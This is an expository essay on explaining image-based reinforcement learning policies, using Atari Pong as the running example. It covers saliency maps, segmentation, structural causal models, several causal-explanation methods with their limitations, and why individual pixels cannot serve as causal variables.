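# Explaining image-based reinforcement learning policies with segmentation and saliency maps

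## Policies that act on images, and what a causal explanation of them is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. When the observation is a camera picture or a frame of a video game, the policy is usually a neural network whose inputs are the brightness values of thousands of pixels. Nobody writes this rule by hand, so anyone who wants to know why the agent moved left has to work it out afterwards.

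Saliency maps and segmentation help explain policies that act on images. A saliency map is an overlay that scores each part of the image by how strongly the policy's output depends on it. Segmentation assigns the image's pixels to objects or regions. A causal explanation describes what the action would have been if a particular thing in the scene had been different, and neither tool provides one.

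### From a Pong screen to an action

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles slide up and down at opposite edges of the screen and a ball bounces between them. A player scores a point when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 wins. The state is everything that determines what can happen next, namely the positions of the ball and paddles, the ball's speed and direction, and the score. The actions that matter are moving up, moving down and staying still. The reward is the change in score, which is +1 when the player wins a point, −1 when it loses one and 0 otherwise.

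In Pong, the agent has to start moving well before the ball reaches its side, and the reward comes later still. Q-values account for this delay. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. The usual definition shrinks later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, a point won 50 steps from now counts as about 0.6 of a point won now. Suppose the ball is heading for the bottom corner, "down" has a Q-value of 0.5 and "up" has one of −0.6. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value chooses "down".

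*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) showed that a network could estimate these values from the screen alone. The console produces colour frames of 210 by 160 pixels, sixty times a second. The program turns a frame grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels, then stacks the last four such squares, which makes 28,224 numbers. The first layer of the network slides 16 filters, each 8 by 8 pixels, across the stack in steps of four pixels. Each filter responds strongly wherever the patch under it matches a certain pattern, producing 16 maps of 20 by 20 values. The second layer applies 32 filters to those maps and produces 32 maps of 9 by 9. The third layer has 256 units that each combine all of these values, and the last layer outputs a Q-value for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value and repeats it for four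 frames, so it makes about fifteen decisions a second.

Training used only the screen, the score and the list of legal actions, with no labels for objects such as the ball. After each step, the algorithm moved the Q-value of the chosen action slightly towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In 2013, the trained network won by 20 points on average, while an expert human player lost by 3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that deep reinforcement learning has since passed human scores on all the Atari games. The network has changed less. A 2015 version has three filter layers (32, 64 and 64 filters) and 512 units instead of 256, as listed in *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022), and Blüml and colleagues still used it for all but one of their standard deep agents.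 Some newer training methods give each action a probability instead of a Q-value, but the resulting policy can be explained in much the same way.

### The game state behind the picture

Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* that the Atari console keeps the whole situation of a game in 128 bytes of memory. These bytes are the game state. The console draws the image from them, but the agent never has access to them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) represent this process as a causal graph in which the game state determines the pixels, the pixels determine the network's outputs, and the outputs determine the action.

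A single Pong frame shows where the ball is but not where it is going. A ball in mid-screen looks the same whether it is moving toward the agent or the opponent, yet the two cases call for different moves. A second frame reveals the direction. If the ball is at column 40 in one frame and column 44 in the next, it is moving right. Frame stacking is used for this reason, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, still treats it as a crucial part of Atari preprocessing. Because the agent receives only every fourth frame, a stack of four covers about a fifth of a second of play. Hausknecht and Stone found no game among the 49 in the standard set of the time in which four frames left part of the state hidden.

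Hausknecht and Stone also trained a network that received one frame at a time, instead of a stack, and carried a memory forward. On average, it did roughly as well as a network given stacked frames. They then looked for the inputs that most strongly activated individual filters in a Pong network with a stack of ten frames. Most filters in the first layer responded only to the paddle, some in the second to a ball moving in a particular direction, and nearly all in the third to the ball and paddle together, including deflections and the ball's velocity. The ball's speed is a single number in the game state, but the network has to reconstruct it from the relation between pixels in different frames.

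### Variables, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model states, for a set of variables, how each one gets its value. In the formulation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, set out, every variable has an equation

$$V_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ are its direct causes among the other variables and $U_i$ is a noise term for whatever the model leaves out. The sign := works in one direction only: the right side fixes the left. Take away the equations, keep the arrows from causes to effects, and what remains is the causal skeleton. One can draw it from background knowledge or estimate it from data. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, simply assume that it is known.

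Pong supplies a model with two variables. The game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height $P$ follows the ball's height $B$. Real paddles need a moment to catch up, but a toy version can squeeze this into one instant:

$$B := U_B \qquad\qquad P := B + U_P$$

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what normally determines it. Setting the paddle to 60 replaces the second equation with $P := 60$ and leaves the ball where it was. Observing the paddle at 60, by contrast, is evidence that the ball is near 60 too.

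A counterfactual asks about one particular case. Say the ball was at height 40 and the paddle at 43. Where would the paddle have been, at that same moment, had the ball been at 60? The calculation has three steps:

1. Recover the noise terms from what happened: $U_B = 40$ and $U_P = 43 - 40 = 3$.
2. Change one variable: replace the first equation with $B := 60$.
3. Recompute the rest with the old noise: $P = 60 + 3 = 63$.

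The answer can be wrong if the equations are wrong. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, warns that the answer depends strongly on how the noise enters the model. In the toy example, if the paddle's equation were $P := B \times U_P$, the same observation would give $U_P = 1.075$ and the answer would change to a paddle position of 64.5.

The meaning of counterfactual sentences is also disputed. "Had the paddle been at 60" could mean that both equations still hold and something earlier was different, so perhaps the ball was at 57. Von Kügelgen and colleagues formalise this "backtracking" reading and show that it usually allows many answers, because several histories lead to the same paddle position. They regard it as suited to other tasks, such as diagnosis, and not as a replacement for the interventional reading. Wang and colleagues use the interventional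 reading for policies, and it is the natural one for asking what an action depends on.

The policy can be included in the model as one more equation. Suppose an agent steers its paddle towards a target height $T := 0.2B + 0.8P$, with weights invented for this example, so that it relies mostly on the opponent's paddle and only a little on the ball. The ball's effect on this policy can be measured in two ways, which Pearl (2013) distinguishes in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. The total effect is how the outcome changes when one sets the variable and lets everything downstream respond. The direct effect is how the outcome changes when one sets the variable and keeps all other factors fixed.

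| What changes | Ball | Opponent's paddle | Agent's target | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 43 | 42.4 | – |
| Ball set to 60, opponent follows | 60 | 63 | 62.4 | +20 |
| Ball set to 60, opponent kept at 43 | 60 | 43 | 46.4 | +4 |
| Opponent set to 63, ball left at 40 | 40 | 63 | 58.4 | +16 |

The ball's total effect is 20 and its direct effect is 4. Someone who measured only the total effect would conclude that the agent tracks the ball very well, while someone who measured only direct effects would miss that the ball causes nearly everything the agent does in ordinary play. In this linear example, the direct effect is the same wherever the opponent's paddle is held, but neural networks aren't linear, so their direct effects depend on that position. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only together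 with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if the aspirin is held at zero, but it does if the aspirin is held at a normal dose.

### Three questions about one action

The invented policy resembles real ones. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents trained on Pong can learn to place their paddle based on the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This finding helps distinguish three questions that people often conflate when they ask "why did it do that?"

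For the Pong agents, saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. Blüml and colleagues argue that this misleads viewers because the agent appears to attend to everything a sensible player would. The map marks the opponent's paddle as important but does not show what the network uses it for.

To find out what would have changed an action, one has to alter something in the game. When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent in Pong, the agent failed even to catch the ball. This result alone is ambiguous, because a Pong screen with one paddle is unlike anything the agent met in training, and the network might fail for that reason. Blüml and colleagues describe a gentler change, which overwrites the opponent's position in the console's memory so that its paddle stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. Each frame still looks like ordinary Pong, and the game gets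 no harder for a human. This change also lowers the agents' scores, which is better evidence that their actions depend on where the opponent's paddle is.

To explain why the policy came to depend on that input, we have to look at its training, because probing the finished network won't reveal the reason. Throughout training, the opponent's paddle was a reliable sign of the ball's height, so a policy could use it without doing any worse. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) partly tests this explanation with a custom version of the game. The agent couldn't get above 15 points in 10,000 rounds of training against an opponent that moved at random whenever the ball was travelling away from it. The paper contrasts this with an opponent that always tracks the ball, and suggests that agents use such an opponent's paddle as an extra cue. The inference is plausible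 but not conclusive, because a partly random opponent may be harder to learn against for other reasons.

All of this concerns a policy that already exists, but one can also train a policy that a person can read from the start, such as a set of rules or a small decision tree over object positions. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, uses the common terms "post-hoc" for explanations produced after training and "intrinsic" for policies that are interpretable by design. Surrogate models fall between the two, as simpler models that imitate a finished policy and that people read in its place. A readable policy is its own explanation, whereas post-hoc explanations and surrogates must also be judged on faithfulness, the degree to which they match what the policy actually computes.

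Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers, in a selection that ends in 2024. Of these, 176 explain a policy as a whole, 90 explain single actions and 13 explain sequences of actions. Among the works on single actions, 54 score the importance of input features, and 32 of those use saliency maps. The true number is higher, since Saulières doesn't claim to list them all. Five works generate an altered state in which the agent would have acted differently, and another five explain actions with causal models. Only 55 of the 238 papers that fall fully within the field compare their explanations with those of another method.

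### From pixels to a causal explanation

A structural causal model needs named variables, which an image-based policy doesn't provide. For Pong, someone has to identify which pixels belong to the ball and to each paddle, then measure their heights from those pixels and the ball's speed from its positions across the four frames. They then have to draw the arrows between these quantities and from them to the action before they can set a variable to a new value and recompute. Segmentation identifies each object's pixels, and a saliency map can suggest which objects should have a variable. An early mistake affects every later step. If the segmentation misses the opponent's paddle, the causal model has no variable for it, and the explanation attributes all 20 units of the shift in the table above to the ball.

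## Causal explanation when the state is a short list of named variables

Some policies take a short list of named variables as input instead of an image. For example, a program that waters a field may receive the humidity, crop weight and solar radiation each day and return an amount of water. A causal explanation can start from these variables directly, without first finding objects in a picture. Wang and colleagues developed a method for such policies that scores each variable by how much the action would have changed if that variable had been slightly different.

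### From recorded behaviour to an importance score

The method starts from a trained policy with its Q-values, a record of the policy running, and the causal skeleton. The skeleton has arrows between variables at the same moment (humidity affects crop weight) and from one moment to the next (today's crop weight affects tomorrow's). Arrows from the state to the action represent the policy. Wang and colleagues draw an arrow to the action from every state variable, then use the data to determine which ones matter.

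The equations come from the record, under the assumption that noise is additive:

$$V_i = f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i) + U_i$$

The function $f_i$ can have any shape, but the noise $U_i$ is added to its result. For each variable, a small neural network or a linear regression learns to predict it from its direct causes. Subtracting the prediction from the observed value then recovers the noise, as it did for the opponent's paddle in Pong.

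To explain action $a$ in state $s$, one recovers all the noise terms, adds a small amount $\delta$ to variable $S_i$, and recomputes everything downstream, including the action. The score is the size of the change in the action divided by $\delta$:

$$w_i = \frac{\left|A_{S_i = s_i + \delta} - a\right|}{\delta}$$

Here $A_{S_i = s_i + \delta}$ is the recomputed action. The variables' scores form the importance vector. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical example [0.8, 0.1, 0.1] for humidity, crop weight and radiation, where a small change in humidity would change the irrigation eight times as much as the same change in either of the others. In their experiments, they compute each score with $\delta$ added and again with $\delta$ subtracted, then average the two.

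The action's equation is itself fitted to the record, so it is in effect a surrogate model of the policy. If the policy always takes the same action in the same state, the action's true noise is zero, and any noise the method recovers is the surrogate's error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect model biases the scores and suggest reporting a measure of confidence with each score. Anyone who has the policy network could avoid the surrogate's error by using the network as the action's equation.

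### A worked example

Wang and colleagues illustrate the score with a problem that lasts a single step. Its main equations are

$$S_2 = c_{12} S_1 + U_2 \qquad\qquad A = c_1 S_1 + c_2 S_2^2 + c_3 S_3 + U_a$$

so $S_1$ affects the action both directly and by way of $S_2$. Let $c_1 = c_2 = 1$, $c_{12} = 2$, $S_1 = 1$, $U_2 = 0$ and $\delta = 0.1$. The terms $c_3 S_3$ and $U_a$ stay the same throughout and cancel out.

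| What changes | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | $S_1 + S_2^2$ | Change divided by $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 5 | – |
| $S_1$ raised, $S_2$ follows | 1.1 | 2.2 | 5.94 | 9.4 |
| $S_1$ raised, $S_2$ kept at 2 | 1.1 | 2 | 5.1 | 1 |

The total effect gives $S_1$ a score of 9.4, and the direct effect gives it a score of 1. Wang and colleagues equate the direct effect with what a saliency map measures and call it associational. That label is debatable, because changing one input while keeping the others fixed is also an intervention. $S_2$ affects only the action, so both calculations give it 4.1.

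With the noise left in, the general formula for the first variable's score is

$$w_1 = c_1 + c_2 c_{12}\left(c_{12}(2 s_1 + \delta) + 2 u_2\right)$$

The method recovers the noise because the score for $S_1$ depends on $u_2$. If the noise had been 1 instead of 0, $S_2$ would have started at 3, where its square rises more steeply, and the score for $S_1$ would have been 13.4. An average over many cases would not show this difference.

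The computed importance of $S_1$ also depends on $\delta$, the amount by which $S_1$ is changed. Raising $S_1$ by 0.1 gives 9.4 and lowering it by 0.1 gives 8.6, for an average of 9.0, while raising it by 0.5 gives 11. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against comparing importance vectors computed with different values of $\delta$.

### When the action doesn't change

Many policies choose from a few separate actions, and a small change in the state usually leaves the choice as it was. The action-based score is then zero, exactly as it would be for a variable that has no influence on the action at all. To tell these cases apart, Wang and colleagues define a second score from the Q-values:

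$$w_i^Q = \frac{\left|Q^\pi(s', a') - Q^\pi(s, a)\right|}{\delta}$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the recomputed state and action. A change can register here even if the agent would have done the same thing.

This score can mislead in the opposite direction, because a variable may raise or lower the value of every action equally. Crop pests, for example, reduce the harvest but needn't affect how much water the field should get. Wang and colleagues construct a case with reward $100 S_2 + a S_1$, where both variables and the action lie between −1 and 1. The best policy chooses $a = 1$ when $S_1$ is zero or more and $a = -1$ otherwise, and ignores $S_2$. Yet the Q-value-based score is 100 for $S_2$ and 1 for $S_1$ wherever the perturbation doesn't change the sign of $S_1$.

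They recommend using the action-based score by default and the other as a supplement. But in this example, the action-based score of $S_1$ is positive only when $S_1$ is within $\delta$ of zero. At $S_1 = 0.5$ with $\delta = 0.1$, the action-based score is zero for both variables, and the other score ranks the wrong variable first. Neither formula uses the difference between the two actions' Q-values, $2 S_1$, which would show that the choice depends on $S_1$.

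### Irrigation, Blackjack and Lunar Lander

In the irrigation test, the policy sets each day's water from humidity $H$, crop weight $C$ and radiation $D$ according to the rule

$$I = (D^2 - 0.4H)(1.6C + 0.2)/0.6$$

Wang and colleagues fitted the structural equations to 1,000 simulated trajectories, 10,000 steps in all, and used them to explain the policy's decision on a day with humidity 0.12, crop weight 0.44, radiation 0.70 and irrigation 0.67. They could also score precipitation, which a method that only alters the policy's inputs can't do because the policy doesn't receive it. In the simulation's equations, raising precipitation by 0.1 raises humidity by 0.07 and lowers irrigation by about 0.042, which gives a score of 0.42.

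They also report a higher score for humidity than a saliency method gives, because humidity affects crop weight, which affects irrigation. That path is weak. The printed equations give humidity a direct score of about 0.60 on this day, and the path through crop weight changes that score by less than 5% if the previous irrigation was between 0 and 1.

Blackjack better illustrates what the noise terms mean. The state is the sum of the player's cards, whether the player has an ace that can count as 11, and the dealer's visible card. The agent either draws another card or sticks. It learned by playing complete games and averaging the results. Wang and colleagues fitted the equations to 50,000 games. The noise in the player's sum comes from the random choice of card. If the player had 13 and drew a 5, the counterfactual in which the player starts with 14 keeps the 5 and gives a sum of 19.

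The sums were changed by one point at a time, which rarely altered the choice between drawing and sticking. The player's sum therefore had an action-based score of zero at most steps, although Blackjack players would consider it crucial. The Q-value-based scores were more sensible, and were highest at the first step, where the state was closest to the boundary between drawing and sticking. The ace scored highest at the two steps where removing or adding it would have changed the best action.

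Wang and colleagues then chained several copies of the Blackjack model, one for each step, to measure how earlier events affected the action at step 4. Changes to the player's sum or the dealer's card had about the same effect whenever they occurred, because they carried through to the last state unchanged. Actions had less effect the further back they were.

Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with three engines, has eight state variables: two position coordinates, two speeds, the angle, the rate of rotation, and whether each of the two legs touches the ground. The policy used a form of deep Q-learning, the approach behind the 2013 Atari agent. On one landing, the importance scores peaked in three phases. The angle, rate of rotation and horizontal speed mattered most during free fall, up to about step 70. Vertical speed became more important while the craft braked, as did horizontal position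 and speed after touchdown at about step 170. The scores were close to those of a saliency method and differed only for the positions and the angle, which also affect the action through the leg-contact variables.

All of this fits what one would expect from the tasks, but the evidence is limited because Wang and colleagues mostly judge the scores by whether they make sense on single trajectories. They leave benchmarks and tests with human users to future work.

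### Distance travelled, which the car's policy never reads

The remaining test concerns a car that must cover a fixed distance $X_{\text{goal}}$ as fast as possible and come to rest at the end. Its state consists of its speed $V$, the distance travelled $X$ and the distance left $D = X_{\text{goal}} - X$. The best policy accelerates as hard as it can and then brakes as hard as it can:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} e_{\max} & \text{if } D_t \ge v_{\max}^2/(2e_{\max}) \\ -e_{\max} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

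The threshold is the distance the car needs to stop from top speed. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 4 metres per second every second, it is 50 metres. The inequality in the preprint by Wang and colleagues is reversed, which would make the car brake from a standstill and accelerate towards the obstacle. Their description in words is correct.

On the tested trajectory, $X$ and $D$ both scored zero except around steps 303 to 322, when the car switched to braking, and peaked at 0.502. Speed scored zero throughout. The height of the peak means little by itself, because a larger $\delta$ lowers it and widens the range of steps with nonzero scores, and the paper gives conflicting values for $\delta$ (0.1 of a variable's range in one appendix and 0.01 in another). That $X$ scored as high as $D$ matters more than the peak's height, because the rule above contains only $D$.

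Wang and colleagues count this as a success. They argue that the distance travelled is the physical cause of the distance left, and that a method that ignored this link would produce hypothetical states in which the car is further along the road but no closer to the end.

One can object that the score no longer describes the policy alone. If a simulator supplied $D$ at random, $X$ would score zero even though the policy had not changed. The score also depends on which direction the person who drew the skeleton chose for the arrow between $X$ and $D$. The equation $D = X_{\text{goal}} - X$ can be solved for either variable, and if the arrow ran from $D$ to $X$ instead, $X$ would again score zero.

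The argument about impossible states also applies to the method itself. It scores $D$ by changing $D$ while keeping $X$ fixed, so the two distances no longer add up to the length of the road.

The total effect is still what someone needs if they ask what the car would have done ten metres further on. But someone checking which inputs the controller uses needs the direct effect of $X$, which is zero, and would be misled by the total effect of 0.502. As with the invented Pong policy, an explanation should report both effects or at least make clear which one it gives.

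### Explaining an action by its consequences

An older approach, used in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019), explains an action by following its effects to the reward. The paper mainly uses a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The agent has four actions (build a supply depot, build barracks, train a unit, attack) and nine state variables, such as the numbers of workers and army units.

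In the action influence model of Madumal and colleagues, each arrow in the causal graph is tied to an action. For instance, supply depots and barracks affect the number of army units only when the agent trains units. Each variable therefore has a separate equation for every action that influences it. They drew the graph by hand and fitted the equations by regression while the agent was learning.

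To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the model follows the arrows from depots to army units to destroyed enemy units and buildings. For longer chains, it keeps only the first and last links to avoid overwhelming the reader. To answer "why not barracks?", it compares the actual situation with one in which barracks would have been the better choice. In one example, the agent had one supply depot and the comparison case had three, so the answer was that more depots would serve the agent's goal of destroying more of the enemy.

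This model doesn't include the policy. The explanation assumes that the agent acts to get those rewards, so an agent that built depots because of a quirk in its training would get the same explanation. As a partial check, Madumal and colleagues used the model to predict the agent's next action. With linear regression, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II. The best result was 72.1% for Lunar Lander and 56.9% for a walking robot with continuous actions, which the model can't handle properly.

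They also tested whether the explanations help people, with 120 participants in four equal groups. One group saw only clips of the game, and another received simple explanations that named a relevant variable. The other two received causal explanations, one group in the standard form and the other in a more detailed form. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next, scoring two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

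| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | Compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | – |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | p = 0.930 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 | p = 0.097 |
| Causal, standard | 10.90 | p = 0.006 |

The group without explanations scored little better than the 8 points that answering "I don't know" every time would earn. When Madumal and colleagues counted only correct answers, the standard causal group got about 5.5 of the 8 right and the group without explanations about 4.2. The standard causal explanations also beat the relevant-variable ones (p = 0.034). Participants rated them as more complete and satisfying but did not trust the agent significantly more. The gain in prediction is modest, and it comes from a game with nine variables and a graph that the researchers supplied.

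### Learning the skeleton from data

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, removed the need to draw the graph by hand. Their model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and it finds the arrows with statistical tests. Write $u_i$ for one of the current variables, $v_j$ for one of the next ones, and $u_{-i}$ for all the current variables except $u_i$. The rule is

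$$u_i \in \mathrm{PA}(v_j) \iff u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

$u_i$ is a direct cause of $v_j$ if it still helps predict $v_j$ once all the other current variables are known. A network then learns the equations and how much weight to give each cause under each action. To explain an action, the model simulates several steps ahead and traces the paths from the action to the reward.

Yu and colleagues checked the result in an artificial environment with five state variables, four actions and many misleading correlations. Their method recovered 99.3% of the true dependencies, against 90.0% for a version that used the network's learned weights instead of the tests. In a StarCraft II task about producing marines, the agent kept building supply depots as time went on, so the weaker version wrongly listed the number of depots as depending on the game clock, an error the full method avoided.

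However, the learned graph was missing an arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although workers bring in money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent exploring too little with larger numbers of workers for the data to reveal the link. A graph learned from a policy's own behaviour can only contain causes that the behaviour varied.

The tests also require that variables at the same step don't affect each other, so the model cannot include the arrow from $X$ to $D$ on which the car's score depended. Applied literally, the rule would also discard both $X$ and $D$ because they are redundant: once either is known, the other adds nothing to any prediction. Yu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every statistical independence reflects the structure of the graph.

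They trained some of their agents inside the same causal model they used for the explanations, and these agents performed nearly as well as agents trained with ordinary, densely connected models. They argue that this brings explanations closer to the agent's own view of the environment. Sharing the model does mean that the explanation describes the same world the agent practised in, but the policy is still a separate neural network and may choose actions for reasons other than those in the causal chain.

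### What the methods take for granted

| Method | State variables | Skeleton | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3 to 8 | Given | Additive, recovered for each case |
| Madumal and colleagues | 3 to 14 | Drawn by hand | Left out, since all state variables have observed values |
| Yu and colleagues | 4 to 7 | Learned, with no arrows within a step | Equations that output probabilities |

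Additive noise is the easiest of these assumptions to relax. Wang and colleagues suggest averaging over possible noise values when the data don't determine a single one, or training a generative network that can represent other kinds of noise. They also mention existing algorithms that could estimate the skeleton from data, though these rely on further assumptions, as the missing arrow from workers to money illustrates.

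The record must also contain every important variable, which is a harder requirement to meet. If an unrecorded factor affects two variables, a regression can make their correlation look like an influence of one on the other. Wang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each noise term affects only one variable. In Pong, a model that left out the ball would violate this assumption, because the ball influences how both paddles move.

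Above all, somebody has to choose the variables and measure them at every step. Even the method that learns its own graph depends on this. The StarCraft II interface supplies hundreds of variables, too many for the statistical tests, so Yu and colleagues picked six by hand. The running time of their search grows with the cube of the number of variables, so doubling the variables makes it take about eight times as long. They name the need for a known set of variables as a weakness.

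Wang and colleagues name images as a limitation of their method. They write that an image has many features that interact in complex ways, and that their causal models may struggle to capture those interactions among so many variables. They suggest learning causal variables from the images, but leave that to future work.

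## Why pixels cannot serve as the variables of a causal explanation

The method of Wang and colleagues works on any list of numbers, so in principle it could treat every pixel of an image as a variable. For the Pong agent, this would mean 28,224 variables (four frames of 84 by 84 pixels), each with its own equation, noise term and importance score. This would require a lot of computation, and the scores would still explain very little.

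### Too many pairs, and no arrows between them

Someone has to draw or learn the causal skeleton first. With 28,224 pixel variables, an arrow could connect any of 28,224 × 28,223 ordered pairs, or about 797 million. Describing the objects instead takes only 12 variables, because the ball and the two paddles have two coordinates each, and two frames are enough to determine their speeds. That leaves 132 ordered pairs, which a patient person could check by hand. If the cubic-time search of Yu and colleagues took one second for the 12 variables, it would take about 400 years for the pixels.

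The pixels of a frame don't cause one another, a problem that a faster computer would not solve. The console draws them all from the game state, and brightening one pixel on the screen doesn't change the others. The correct skeleton for a single frame therefore has no arrows between pixels. But the pixels are correlated, because a lit pixel in the middle of the screen usually belongs to the ball and has other lit pixels next to it. An algorithm that receives only pixels has no variable for the ball, so it would tend to explain these correlations by adding incorrect arrows between pixels.

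### What happens when one pixel changes

A causal variable should mean the same thing in every observation, as humidity does, but a pixel's meaning changes between frames. The pixel at row 40, column 40 can show the ball in one frame and the background in the next. Changing its brightness damages the ball in the first frame and adds a speck to an empty area in the second, so no single equation describes how the pixel affects the policy. Averaging the pixel's importance over a whole game doesn't solve this, because the average depends heavily on how often the ball passes through that spot.

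The pixels also change together. Suppose the ball covers two by two pixels and we want to know what the agent would have done if the ball had been four columns further to the right. Four pixels must go dark and four others must light up in each of the four frames, which makes 32 changes. Making just one of them produces a ball with a missing corner or a stray dot beside it, which the game never draws. Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's function may not be well defined on images like this. The network will still return an output, since it can process any 28,224 numbers, but it wasn't trained on such images, so there is no reason to expect the output to be sensible.

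Adding the ball to the model as a further variable, with arrows from its pixels, would not repair the model. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) explains that pixels don't cause the features of an image but constitute them, as atoms constitute a table. One thing can cause another only if the two can be manipulated independently, at least to some extent, and nobody can move the ball in a picture without changing pixels.

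Finally, many images share one meaning. "The ball is heading for the bottom corner" is true of frames with different scores, different paddle positions and slightly different ball positions. Pixels can also change without any change in the situation. A small amount of carefully chosen noise can alter a network's output even though a person sees the same picture. So if changing some pixels changes the action, it doesn't follow that the policy responds to the ball or to anything else that has a name.

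### Three classes of intervention on an image

Atrey and colleagues divide interventions into those that change only the pixels, those that also change the game state, and those that change the pixels, the game state and the "semantic concepts" a person uses to describe the scene.

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concepts of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Stays | Stay | Adding noise that a person can't see |
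| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Stay | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Change | Teleporting the agent to a new position |

Turning a Pong screen upside down is a semantics-preserving intervention. Every height changes, but the vertical distance between the ball and each paddle stays the same, with its direction reversed. In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that unintentionally changes relevant things besides its target. For example, teleporting an agent to test whether its position matters also changes its distance from everything else on the screen.

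The class of an intervention depends on the question being asked. Turning the Pong screen upside down preserves the distance between ball and paddle but changes whether the ball is in the lower half. When Blüml and colleagues froze the opponent's paddle in the console's memory, the ball's path stayed the same, so the intervention preserves what matters for a question about the ball. Painting over the same paddle on the screen would be a distortion, because the paddle would still be there in the game. According to Atrey and colleagues, most saliency maps rely on distortions. They change the game state instead when they test the conclusions people draw from such maps.

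A causal explanation most needs an intervention that changes one chosen concept and leaves the others alone, but the table has no separate row for it. Going by the columns, it would count as fat-hand, since it too changes all three. The difference is that a fat-hand intervention also changes something beyond the chosen concept, which one can check only with a list of the other concepts that matter.

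### What a usable variable must satisfy

These obstacles suggest what to look for instead:

- The variable refers to the same thing in every frame.
- One can change it alone, or at least knows what else will change with it.
- The policy's action depends on it, directly or through other variables.
- Together with the other variables, it leaves out little that affects the action.

Pixels do well on the last two points, because the action depends on them and they contain everything the policy receives, but they fail on the first two.

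The ball's height can meet all four conditions, but changing it alone takes some care. Chalupka and colleagues call a quantity computed from many pixels a macro-variable. They define an intervention on a macro-variable as replacing the image with one in which that variable has its new value and the other macro-variables keep their old ones. Height and speed are separate variables even though both come from the same pixels, so an intervention on height must leave speed unchanged. Suppose the ball's heights in the four frames are 34, 36, 38 and 40. Adding 10 to each gives 44, 46, 48 and 50, which raises the current height to 50 and keeps the speed at 2 per frame. Adding 10 only to the last gives 34, 36, 38 and 50, which changes the speed too, because the ball appears to have jumped.

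Sometimes no such image exists. Chalupka and colleagues give the example of $x$ and $2x$, which cannot be two distinct causal variables because neither can change without the other. In Wang and colleagues' car example, the distance travelled and the distance left have the same problem on a road of fixed length. By this standard, the model should have contained only one of them, which would have avoided the dispute over the direction of the arrow between them.

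### Finding the visual cause of a behaviour

Chalupka and colleagues also asked how to construct a suitable variable from pixels when nobody knows in advance what matters. They put two images in the same causal class if the behaviour is equally likely whichever one is shown, and they define the "visual cause" of the behaviour as the variable that records an image's class.

Their main example shows why correlations are not enough to find it. A hidden coin toss decides whether an image contains a vertical bar, and a second one decides whether it contains a horizontal bar. The behaviour becomes more likely if the image has a horizontal bar, and also if the first coin came up heads, regardless of what is in the image. With invented numbers, the behaviour might have a probability of 0.1, plus 0.3 for a horizontal bar and plus 0.5 for heads on the first coin.

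| Image | Probability when one merely observes the image | Probability when an experimenter draws the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Both bars | 0.9 | 0.65 |

Drawing the image by hand does not change the coin, so the coin contributes its average of 0.25 in every row of the last column. The vertical bar is the better predictor of the two, but adding one to an image has no effect. Chalupka and colleagues call the vertical bar a spurious correlate.

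They prove that images with the same probability in the middle column almost always have the same probability in the last one. Exceptions occur only by coincidence. For example, if the horizontal bar and the coin each added 0.4, an image with only a horizontal bar and one with only a vertical bar would both have a probability of 0.5 in the middle column, although drawing them would have different effects. Apart from such cases, one experiment per row is enough to label every image, and a neural network can then learn to recognise the classes.

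In a test on images of this kind, Chalupka and colleagues trained a second procedure to make the smallest change to an image that would switch the behaviour on or off. It failed almost 40% of the time at first and about 6% after twenty rounds of checking its attempts and retraining. By then it added or removed horizontal bars and ignored the vertical ones. A second test used handwritten digits and human judges. They deliberately chose problems that are easy for computer vision, so the results show that the approach can work but not that it scales to a video game.

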